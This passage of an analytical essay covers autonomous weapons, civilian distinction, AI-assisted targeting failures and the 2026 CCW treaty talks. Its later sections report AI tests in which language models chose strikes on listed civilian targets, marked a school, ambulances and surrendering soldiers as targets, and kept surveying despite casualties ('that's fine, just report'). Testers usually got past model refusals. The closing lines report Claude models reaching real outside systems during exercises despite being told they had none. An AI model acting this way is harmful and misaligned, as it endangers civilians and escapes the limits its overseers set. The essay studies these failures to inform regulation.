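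Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final call. The reports do not suggest that Maven ordered the attack. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strikes on the school and a sports facility, and that these were war crimes. According to 凤凰网, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the attack on the school as of 20 September.

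It is hard to tell how much difference the AI made. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and planners working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. But Maven reportedly cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes, and a slower process would have given people more time to look at a recent picture. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

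A human reviewer who consults the same database as the software adds little protection, much like a second copy of a program looking at the same picture. At Minab, as at Uruzgan, somebody already had the information that could have prevented the attack without better image recognition.

### Nobody looking for civilians

In each of these cases, the system matched something to a category: anything in a chosen area, a propane tank, a suspected militant or a Revolutionary Guard facility. Even a correct match may not help determine whether protected people are present. For example, a propane tank still matches its category when a child is standing beside it.

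People can notice things they are not looking for. The helicopter pilots at Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, though they had not been sent to look for them. A program built to recognise fuel tanks cannot react to such clothes unless its designers have added that ability. Over Zaporizhzhia, a pilot with a video link might have seen the people below the building and turned away, if he had wanted to spare them.

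Comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers overstates how well soldiers can tell who they are hitting in some kinds of attack. Gunners who shell a map reference can't see who is standing there, and the cruise missiles that hit the school in Minab had no pilots who could have noticed a playground. A weapon that seeks out fuel tanks should be compared with whatever the army would otherwise have used against them.

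Designers could make the weapon search for people and abandon its attack if it finds any. The standard detector that Venkat and Anjali tested on thermal images found 54.5% of the people in them. If it had that chance of detecting each of three people independently, it would find at least one about 91% of the time. People sheltering beside a building are harder to see, and whatever hides one may hide all three, so the true figure would probably be lower. The army would also have to accept that false alarms would cancel many attacks. Larry Lewis, the analyst who studied American civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for features in their AI tools that prevent civilian harm, and therefore don't get them.

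### What a handful of cases can show

These cases show how machines and the people using them can fail, including in ways that laboratory tests would miss, such as a correction in the wrong database. They do not provide an error rate, because other cases may never become public. The Bakhmut test became known because a manufacturer talked about it, and the Zaporizhzhia drone because its wreckage fell where the enemy could collect it. Officers chose to speak about Lavender, and the attack on Minab killed too many children to escape attention. If an autonomous drone killed one farmer in an empty district, the death might never be reported. A report would be even less likely if the drone recognised the farmer and flew on.

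Soldiers' records have the same gap, so a list of machine failures cannot show that machines do worse than soldiers. Nor do the Kunar and Uruzgan attacks show that machines would do better.

Decision-support systems could supply some of the missing numbers, because they can log every recommendation and every human response. An army could count how many proposed targets its reviewers rejected, then investigate random samples of the approved and rejected targets. To estimate the hit rate, it would also have to sample people and places the software never flagged. The reported check of Lavender covered only people the system had marked. Lewis argues that the greatest risk is failing to check results afterwards, whoever made the decision, because an army that doesn't assess its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

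### More strikes and fewer mistakes per strike

Even a real improvement in each decision could leave civilians worse off if the army makes many more decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review each one. The expected number of wrong strikes is

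wrong strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are wrong

so the total rises whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Situation | Strikes | Share that are wrong | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People select the targets | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Software helps, with the same number of strikes | 100 | 1% | 1 |
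| Software helps, with ten times as many strikes | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| The same, but with weaker evidence for the 900 extra targets | 1,000 | 1% for the first 100, 3% for the rest | 28 |

In the third row, each decision is five times as reliable as before, but the number of wrong strikes still doubles. The last row may be closer to what happens in a long campaign, because planners are likely to attack the clearest targets first. An Axios report that O'Connor cites says the American commander in the region told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A force in that position can slow down or accept targets it is less sure about.

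Counting strikes also doesn't show how many people each mistake kills. If the school and the sports facility were the only wrong targets on the first day in Iran, fewer than 0.2% of the targets were wrong, but more than 150 people died at the school alone.

The argument works only if the additional strikes would not have happened otherwise. If an army hits the same 1,000 targets in a day instead of a year, the harm comes sooner but does not grow, unless the hurry causes more mistakes. Without the software, an army might also shell a whole district because it could not find the fighters in it, in which case even the third row could be an improvement. Faster strikes might also save lives by shortening a war. The war in Iran is a poor example of this, since the fighting was still going on nearly nine months later, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. But one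 war is not enough to tell whether faster strikes would shorten others.

Autonomous weapons could increase the number of attacks further, because the supply of pilots limits how many piloted drones an army can use at once. The small computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars, and Russia launched them at Zaporizhzhia in waves. If autonomous drones made half as many wrongful attacks per mission as piloted ones, an army that flew three times as many missions would still make 50% more wrongful attacks.

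## What campaigners, the Red Cross and governments argue

The campaign for a ban began more than a decade before these attacks, so it had to rely on predictions. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. One of its main arguments was that such weapons could not meet the requirement of distinction, largely because they could not interpret people's intentions. Heller's case of the children with toy guns comes from this argument. *Losing Humanity* also predicted that the weapons would lack compassion and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they caused.

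In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which demanded a ban before armies acquired the weapons. If the only objection is that machines currently discriminate badly, armies should wait until their d′ is higher. That is an argument for a moratorium like the one Heyns called for that year. To justify a permanent ban, the campaign had to show either that machines would never discriminate well enough or that killing by machine was wrong for some other reason.

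### The Red Cross position

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended two prohibitions on autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. Its March 2026 paper keeps both prohibitions. Some of the recommendations depend more than others on how badly machines tell protected people from lawful targets.

| Recommendation | Connection with distinction | Would better recognition software remove the reason for it? |
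|---|---|---|
| Prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | A commander cannot judge in advance strikes he cannot foresee | Only if users could also predict its remaining mistakes |
| Prohibit weapons designed or used to attack people | Civilians and fighters who are hors de combat are hard to recognise | Only in part, because the ICRC also gives ethical reasons |
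| Limit the rest by type of target, area, duration, scale and the presence of civilians | The weapon meets fewer people it could wrongly attack | Largely, though limits also help when software fails |

In a working paper for the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) asked that any future treaty include the ban on targeting people directly and restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Tanks and warships qualify, but Sassòli's bridge does not, because it is a military objective only while its location or use makes it one. The restriction would therefore bar autonomous weapons from attacking many of the targets that require the most judgement.

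The word "directly" is important because a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could destroy a tank with four soldiers inside but could not shoot the same soldiers after they climbed out. That is inconsistent if the aim is to stop machines from killing people, but it makes more sense as a rule about recognition. A machine can identify a tank without judging anyone's behaviour, but it would have to judge whether the soldiers standing beside it may be wounded or surrendering.

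The ICRC had given its ethical reasons earlier, and more tentatively, in a paper excerpted by the Arms Control Association. The paper said that the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity could together "perhaps" rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. By 2021, the ICRC was recommending that states prohibit them.

### The claim that autonomy protects civilians

The United States has argued against new prohibitions by claiming that autonomous weapons could distinguish protected people from lawful targets better than soldiers do. Its working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) drew on existing state practice to identify ways the technology behind these weapons might help protect civilians. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the United Nations group, the United States listed using these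 benefits among the main humanitarian challenges that the technology posed. A delegation that accepts this has to consider both the civilians a ban might protect and those it might fail to save.

Another United States statement from that month, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), lists five ways autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians. The first column of the table paraphrases the list.

| American example | What it could improve | Does a machine have to select the target? |
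|---|---|---|
| Munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves | Fewer deaths from weapons left behind | No |
| Greater awareness of civilians on the battlefield | The human attacker's d′ | No |
| Better estimates of what an attack will do | Protection of bystanders | No |
| Automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement | Speed and precision, and possibly the machine's d′ | Yes |
| Less need to fire at once in self-defence | A higher firing threshold | Not always, since remote control also protects the operator |

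Only the automated selection and engagement of targets clearly requires an autonomous weapon. Armies could get most of the other benefits under a treaty that banned autonomous weapons, provided it still allowed sensors, decision-support systems and self-destructing munitions. Precision is also different from discrimination, because a missile can hit exactly the building planners chose and still kill many schoolchildren, as happened at Minab.

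The American argument has since become more general. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (October 2025), the United States told a United Nations committee that AI applications "will reduce unintentional harm during conflict" by improving commanders' awareness of the situation. The 2018 paper had described only potential benefits. But the new claim is about decision support for human attackers, so it gives no reason to let machines select targets.

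The American delegate did not repeat the claim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate made a similar claim, saying that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could significantly reduce harm and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, but he gave no figures. Two months earlier, a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own targets had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. One attack doesn't refute a claim about what such weapons could do, but the claim needs more support than a delegate's word. Governments that own these weapons are in the best position to compare their performance with soldiers', and publishing good results would help their case.

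Some governments resist a treaty for reasons that do not depend on how accurate the machines are. India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security situations. According to the United Nations, Turkey told the expert group that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is sufficient. A government can hold that view even if it thinks machines are bad at recognising civilians, because the law already forbids using a weapon where it would be indiscriminate.

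### An objection that engineers could remove

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer warned supporters of a ban against relying mainly on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. They pointed out that this argument depends on the state of technology. If machines learned to make the distinction, the objection would disappear, and the campaign would already have conceded that accuracy was what mattered. They recommended putting human dignity first.

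Opponents of a ban had noticed the same weakness. In a *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American research institute, said that arguments for a ban based on current technology "make little sense". It asked what would happen if technology improved, and mentioned the sensors and software that let self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. Self-driving cars don't have to tell civilians from fighters, so the comparison makes the task look easier than it is. But a purely technical objection to autonomous weapons could still fail if the technology improved.

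The warning also came from inside the movement, in a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that opposes autonomous weapons, published in the campaign's early days without endorsing it. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* accepts that a machine might sometimes discriminate as well as a person, or better, for example in smoke or under fire. It argues that if poor discrimination were the main concern, the right response would be regulation and slow deployment until the technology was good enough. A ban, it argues, needs a separate principle that machines should not decide to kill people. The essay presents this principle as a new one that its supporters declare and do not claim to derive from existing law.

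The essay's best evidence is the treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area. States banned these weapons because of the harm they do to civilians, but exempted some that carry fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, and be able to destroy and deactivate itself. Designers could therefore escape the ban by making a weapon more selective, and the exempted weapons arguably count as autonomous. A 1995 protocol, by contrast, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, however accurately they can be aimed.

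Rosert and Sauer's warning has partly come true, because Sharkey's objections about sensing and common sense are much weaker than they were. The objection about local knowledge has held up better. Governments can reasonably make a treaty based on what machines can do now and revise it if the facts change. Rosert and Sauer show that distinction is a poor basis for a permanent ban on all autonomous weapons, but it may still be a good basis for strict limits.

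The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has changed its emphasis. In its statement to the *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025), it described itself as a coalition of over 270 organisations working against threats to "humanity and human dignity". It wants rules that secure meaningful human control and counter "digital dehumanisation", its name for the way technology can reduce the value placed on people. A month earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had urged the expert group to "reject the automation of killing", a demand that applies even to accurate machines.

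Campaigners still argue that autonomous weapons endanger civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". This argument is compatible with the argument from dignity, but distinction gives an enemy soldier in uniform no protection from a machine while he is fighting. The argument from dignity covers him because it is an objection to the way he dies, even when the law allows someone to kill him.

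### Distinction as respect

Robert Sparrow gives one of the fullest versions of the dignity argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He concedes that the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings. But he asks why attackers have to distinguish fighters from civilians. If the only purpose is to reduce deaths, militaries should use whichever makes fewer mistakes, soldiers or machines.

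Sparrow draws another purpose for distinction from a 1972 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that hostility towards a person must be a response to something about that person. A soldier who shoots at an enemy can say he did so because the enemy was fighting him. If he kills a child to frighten her father into surrendering, he has no such reason to give her, because he is only using her to put pressure on someone else. On this view, distinction expresses respect between people, even while they are trying to kill each other.

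The argument against autonomous weapons can be set out in four steps:

1. An attacker owes his enemy respect as a person, even in war.
2. To show that respect, a person has to decide to attack him because of something about him.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person makes that decision about the individual it kills.
4. The attack therefore fails to respect him, even if he is a lawful target and the machine has identified him correctly.

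Nothing in this argument depends on d′ or on the firing threshold, so better software cannot answer it.

One can object that a person did decide, since the commander who launched the weapon chose the area and the kind of target, and may have had good reasons concerning the fighters there. Gunners who shell a map reference know just as little about the individuals they kill. If they respect their victims, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon at the same position seems to as well, and if they don't, the dignity argument implies that a great deal of ordinary warfare is wrong too. Sparrow distinguishes between weapons on a tight leash, where the commander has decided to attack a unit he has just looked at, and weapons on a long leash, where he has decided hardly anything about the people the weapon will find. The dignity argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that roam widely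 than against autonomous weapons in general.

People also disagree about what respect requires. Sparrow accepts that this depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of the dead, so public opinion has some bearing on the argument. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports a survey commissioned by campaigners in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Respondents may want such weapons controlled because they expect them to malfunction, so the survey doesn't show that they would think it disrespectful for an accurate machine to kill a soldier. Engineers may be unable to remove the objection about respect, but conventions can change, and a generation that has grown used to the weapons might drop it.

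The ICRC essay reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Arkin counts machines' lack of anger as an advantage, but the essay argues that anger "humanizes violence" because it comes from creatures who can die and who struggle to survive. People who feel the losses of a war can also decide that they have had enough. The author fears that machines would carry on a conflict that no longer had anything to do with human grievances. This worry is mostly about losing control of wars, and it would apply even if every killing were justified.

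### The price of keeping people in charge

Trabucco and Heller reply that if machines became better than soldiers at telling protected people from lawful targets, a ban would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that humans could do the killing. In the hypothetical town, if soldiers had a d′ of 3.29 and machines a d′ of 4, as in the earlier table, a ban would put 27 more civilians in danger.

This reply is effective because opponents need to rely on dignity alone only if machines tell protected people from lawful targets better than soldiers do, and in that case acting on the dignity argument means more civilians die. If machines are worse at it, the argument from distinction already supports keeping them away from civilians, and dignity is an additional reason.

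Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that morality often forbids acts even when they would save lives. Most people think it is wrong, for example, to torture a prisoner's child to make him reveal where a bomb is. But the torturer would be using the child, whereas the 27 people in the town die because soldiers mistook them for fighters. Sparrow's account does little to show that a soldier respects such victims more than a machine would, since a soldier who shoots a farmer by mistake is responding to an enemy fighter who exists only in his mind. Respect between persons matters most when the attacker has identified his target correctly, as with an enemy soldier who is still fighting. The dignity argument might therefore justify protecting fighters from machines even if doing so has some drawbacks, but it is a less convincing reason to accept more mistakes about civilians.

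A better answer is that a ban on autonomous weapons need not leave soldiers with only their eyes and rifles. They could use the same cameras and recognition software as decision support, with a person choosing each target. The number of extra civilians killed because of a ban would then be the difference between the deaths caused by the best weapon under human control and those caused by the autonomous weapon, which may be much smaller than 27. The ICRAC essay makes this comparison for a building that may contain civilians. A robot that recognises people carrying weapons would probably kill fewer civilians than a 500-pound bomb on the roof, but a robot under remote control might do as well. The essay acknowledges that remote control will sometimes be impossible, because the link fails or the robot is too small to send a clear picture. In those situations, a ban would still lead to more civilian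 deaths.

Keeping a person in charge shows respect for the people targeted only if that person gives them real consideration. An officer who approves a name on Lavender's list after 20 seconds has formally decided to kill a man but has considered almost nothing about him. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should object to this too.

The most difficult case for the essay's own position is a missile that calls off its attack if it fails to recognise a suitable target or detects people nearby. Only a machine could act on the missile's sensor data in the last fraction of a second before impact. The machine would in effect be deciding whether someone lives, but it could only spare people whom a human had already decided to put at risk. A sensible rule would allow this, and the case shows that a treaty could limit a machine's ability to start an attack without limiting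 its ability to stop one.

### What the draft text requires

States have negotiated about these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, mainly restates existing law on distinction. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that make civilians the object of attack, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It places these duties on states and people, "not on machines".

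The draft therefore does not compare how well machines and soldiers tell protected people from lawful targets. It sets no maximum error rate or required level of certainty for firing. An army could comply while using a poor machine if there were no civilians in the area, and sending even an excellent machine somewhere unpredictable could violate the rules.

Its requirements on control are more specific. The draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with the law, and lists measures that states should take:

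- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements;
- restrict the weapons to military objects;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself.

Several of these measures address problems from earlier sections. A limit on engagements caps how often a weapon can repeat a mistake before someone intervenes. A ban on learning during the mission keeps the weapon as it was when inspectors tested it. Restricting weapons to military objects would, if taken literally, rule out attacks on people, but the draft uses the word "should", which is weaker than the prohibition the ICRC wants.

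The draft also asks states to test the weapons in realistic simulations and to reduce bias in data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at a consultation wanted a closer link between algorithmic bias and the principle of distinction. The link is clear for software that treats every man of military age as a fighter, because this bias means mistaking civilian men for lawful targets.

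The version the group adopted in September 2026 is weaker. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. France's delegate said the text omitted several subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement and control. The American delegate said the group had needed more time on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified weapons.

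The agreed text requires "control and human judgment", but governments read these words differently. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. Turkey said for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Austria, which joined the same consensus, insists that humans must always remain in control. A commander who programs a weapon, launches it and loses contact with it might satisfy Turkey's reading but probably not Austria's.

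### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. Most governments wanted negotiations, though the counts of governments in favour measure different things.

| When in 2026 | States in favour | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| August | Over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW | Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the group's text |
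| 29 October | 163, with 5 against and 9 abstaining | A United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument |
| Midway through the conference | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The August figure comes from a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026). The figure of 98 is the campaign's own count, published as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The October resolution drew more support partly because an "instrument" need not be binding. Løvold says the five states that voted against the resolution were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

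The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Before the conference, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

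The talks ran into overtime before reaching a compromise early on 21 November. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the 128 parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing.

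Thöni said the coming work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows states to regulate. A weapon that attacks people but rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter would be the hardest to classify. The ICRC proposes that states prohibit such a weapon, however accurate it becomes. If states judged it only by distinction, they would have to consider how often it makes mistakes, where an army intends to use it and what soldiers would do in its place.

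## General-purpose AI models as target selectors, and what follows for AI agents

Governments have negotiated mainly about weapons whose software recognises a few kinds of object, but armies have started using general-purpose models, which companies do not build as weapons. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that American forces used large language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Two public tests give some indication of how these models respond when a person asks them to choose targets, but neither measures how accurately they would choose.

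### Choosing from a list of targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models played governments. Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Another model summarised each turn before the next began.

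Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, such as an airbase, and five were on targets used by both civilians and armed forces (dual-use targets), such as a power station. The other five were on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Each of the three models played 30 simulations, 10 in each of three regions.

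| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The refugee camp was listed as a refugee camp, so a model that chose to bomb it had not mistaken it for something else. The test therefore does not measure d′. It resembles cases where soldiers hurt people they knew to be civilians, the kind of wrongdoing Arkin most expected machines to avoid. His ethical governor would have blocked all of these civilian strikes, because the targets were correctly labelled and a simple prohibition would have covered them.

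The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. In each simulation, six countries could take three actions on each of 14 turns, for up to 252 actions, and a player choosing at random would have hit civilian targets 42 times. The models' civilian strikes were clustered: Gemini 2.5's roughly 27 all fell in five simulations and LLaMA 3.1's roughly 104 fell in 20, so both averaged about five in each simulation that had any. One attack on civilians may have led the other countries to retaliate in kind.

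The choices also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to assign an expected number of civilian deaths to each strike on a dual-use or civilian target. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one or two decisions would not have shown this increase.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged them to attack. The simulation also left out the uncertainty and random events of a real war, and no people played it, so nobody knows how often officers with the same list would have chosen a civilian target. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

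### Marking targets in pictures

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 newer models in November 2026. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the company built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. It generated pictures from almost 200 camera views, like those from attack and observation drones, and asked the models to mark the military targets.

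Most models marked targets when asked directly, and they often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. According to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%. These figures mainly show how readily each model took part. They are not error rates, because they include correctly marked tanks and soldiers.

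The models also marked targets in real satellite images of Minab, taken in 2024 and 2025, before the American strike on the school. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that, when asked plainly, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials and three OpenAI models never marked it.

The 69% rate is a serious failure, and an outdated database can't explain it, because the model worked from images recent enough to show the school's separate compound. But all the trials concern one school, so they don't show how often the model would mark schools in general. One also can't say that the model did worse than human analysts without knowing how often they would make the same mistake with the same images.

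The OpenAI models' perfect result is hard to interpret too. Even if the 32 error-free trials were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%. GPT-6 Astra also marked very little in the drone pictures, so it may have left the school unmarked because it declined the task, not because it recognised a school. Calculating d′ would require knowing how often each model marked the real military buildings next door.

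In a third exercise, models surveyed a battlefield through a drone's camera and reported whether they could see people. Each time a model reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model received a picture of the dead and wounded. Most models continued surveying. In one published example, a model wrote in its reasoning that the scene appeared to contain casualties and added "that's fine, just report". In another, GPT-6 Astra surveyed all 30 locations and received pictures of the aftermath following 20 of its reports. When a model refused, the testers could usually get it to continue.

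Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in a deployed weapon. The researchers considered general-purpose models currently too slow, and too demanding for a drone's onboard computers, to select targets in flight. They worried more that someone could use such a model to label large amounts of battlefield footage and train a smaller system on the labels. If the model labelled surrendering soldiers as targets, the smaller system could learn to attack them.

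According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on updates that cover drones.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had already refused to let the American armed forces use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei (2026), its chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February, two days before the war on Iran began. He wrote that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

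Amodei's argument is about present technology. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, and says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. His position is closer to Arkin's support for a moratorium than to the view that killing by machine is always wrong, and better models could remove his objection.

The statement gives no error rates for Claude or for soldiers. Its description of troops also closely resembles the idealised human that Heller criticises, since the soldiers in Kunar and the crew at Uruzgan were professionals too. Its point about reliability is stronger. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares these models with Waymo's self-driving cars, which work only in carefully mapped places, after years of collecting driving data and testing under human supervision. General-purpose models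 have had no comparable preparation for battle.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon said it would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and force it to drop its restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei replied that it made no sense to call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

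The Pentagon's demand has a reasonable basis, because a government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But the law sets no maximum error rate, so "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon to judge whether a model is good enough for a particular use. Anthropic's refusal to supply a product it considers unreliable would not stop the government from buying another.

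Relations then broke down. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, reports that Claude had carried out vital functions within Maven, including intelligence assessments and strike planning, and that the Pentagon had six months to remove it. In August 2026, Shoker and Dorsey called the dispute a "high-stakes confrontation" over who sets the limits for AI in war.

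Shoker and Dorsey think the two sides are arguing about the wrong thing, because a company that refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons can look responsible while its models help people choose targets at great speed. They point out that developers' safety tests concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that developers don't make compliance with the law of war a condition for selling a model. They want armies to test the whole system before using it, including the data, the operators and the time each operator has. A rule against fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Minab strike, which supports their argument.

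### A prohibition depends on recognition

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or the controls of a computer network. Most agents have nothing to do with war, but their developers usually forbid them to harm people. An agent may still cause harm, either because it does not recognise that an action would harm someone or because it recognises this and acts anyway.

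Suppose an agent would cause harm unless the prohibition stopped it. If r is the share of harmful actions it recognises as harmful, and o is the share of those it then declines to take, then

share of harmful actions prevented = r × o

An agent that recognizes 95% of harmful actions (r) and obeys the rule against them 99% of the time when it does (o) would still take about 60 of 1,000 harmful actions. Perfect obedience would reduce that only to 50, but raising recognition to 99% instead would reduce it to 20. In Drinkall's simulations, recognition was close to 100% because the list named the targets, and the failures came from disobedience. Arkin's governor is designed always to obey unless a person overrides it, so its performance depends entirely on recognition.

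For an ordinary agent, r may be low because nothing it can see connects the action to a person. A hospital might tell an agent to shut down unused computers and never to interfere with patient care. The agent might then turn off a machine called "test-07" that nobody has logged in to for a year, not knowing that it passes alarms from the intensive-care ward to the nurses. The agent would have obeyed its prohibition as it understood the situation, much as Arkin's governor would with a mislabelled target.

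More intelligence would help only if the agent could find the missing fact, for example by checking where the machine sends data or by asking the ward. Developers often test whether a model refuses an openly harmful request, which measures o. They would also have to test cases in which the harm is real but hard to see, and report those results separately, as with the look-alikes in tests of recognition software.

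Dividing a task into small parts makes any harm harder to recognise. Vals AI notes that models typically refuse to decide on a strike, yet most marked targets or reported where people were. If each agent in a team does one harmless-looking step, none may have enough information to recognise the harm they cause together. A developer could address this by giving one agent a view of the whole task and the power to stop it.

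### What an agent should do in doubt

An agent needs its own counterpart to the presumption of civilian status, because even a well-calibrated model will often be unsure. Suppose it gives an action a probability p of harming someone. If the harm would be H and the action's benefit is B, the agent should go ahead only if

p × H < B

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit, the agent should stop once the probability of harm exceeds 0.1%. Checking a model's estimates at such low probabilities would take thousands of trials. When the possible harm is grave, a fixed rule to stop at any specific sign of danger may be safer than relying on the agent's estimates.

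Some military software already works roughly this way. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes warning systems that look for passing civilians and the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they detect a risk. Pausing by default helps only with risks the system can detect. The pause also has to last until someone resolves the doubt by some means other than ramming the object, which is what Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the simulated drone defence.

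An agent can often ask a person instead of giving up. If a question costs K and the person would catch a share q of the harmful actions, asking is worthwhile when

q × p × H > K

Suppose p is 1%, the agent's owner would give up 1,000 hours of work to avoid the harm, and each question takes six minutes. Asking a single question is then worth the time if the person would catch more than 1% of the harmful actions, which is a low threshold. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions a day would take up 100 hours of people's time, and they would soon start approving everything, as officers reportedly did with the names from Lavender. This would lower q just as the agent came to rely on it. A person who sees only the agent's own summary may also be unable to catch many harmful actions.

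### Pressure without fear

Recent models have done something very similar to "scenario fulfillment", which means fitting new evidence to existing beliefs, even though they were in no danger. Arkin expected machines to avoid it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

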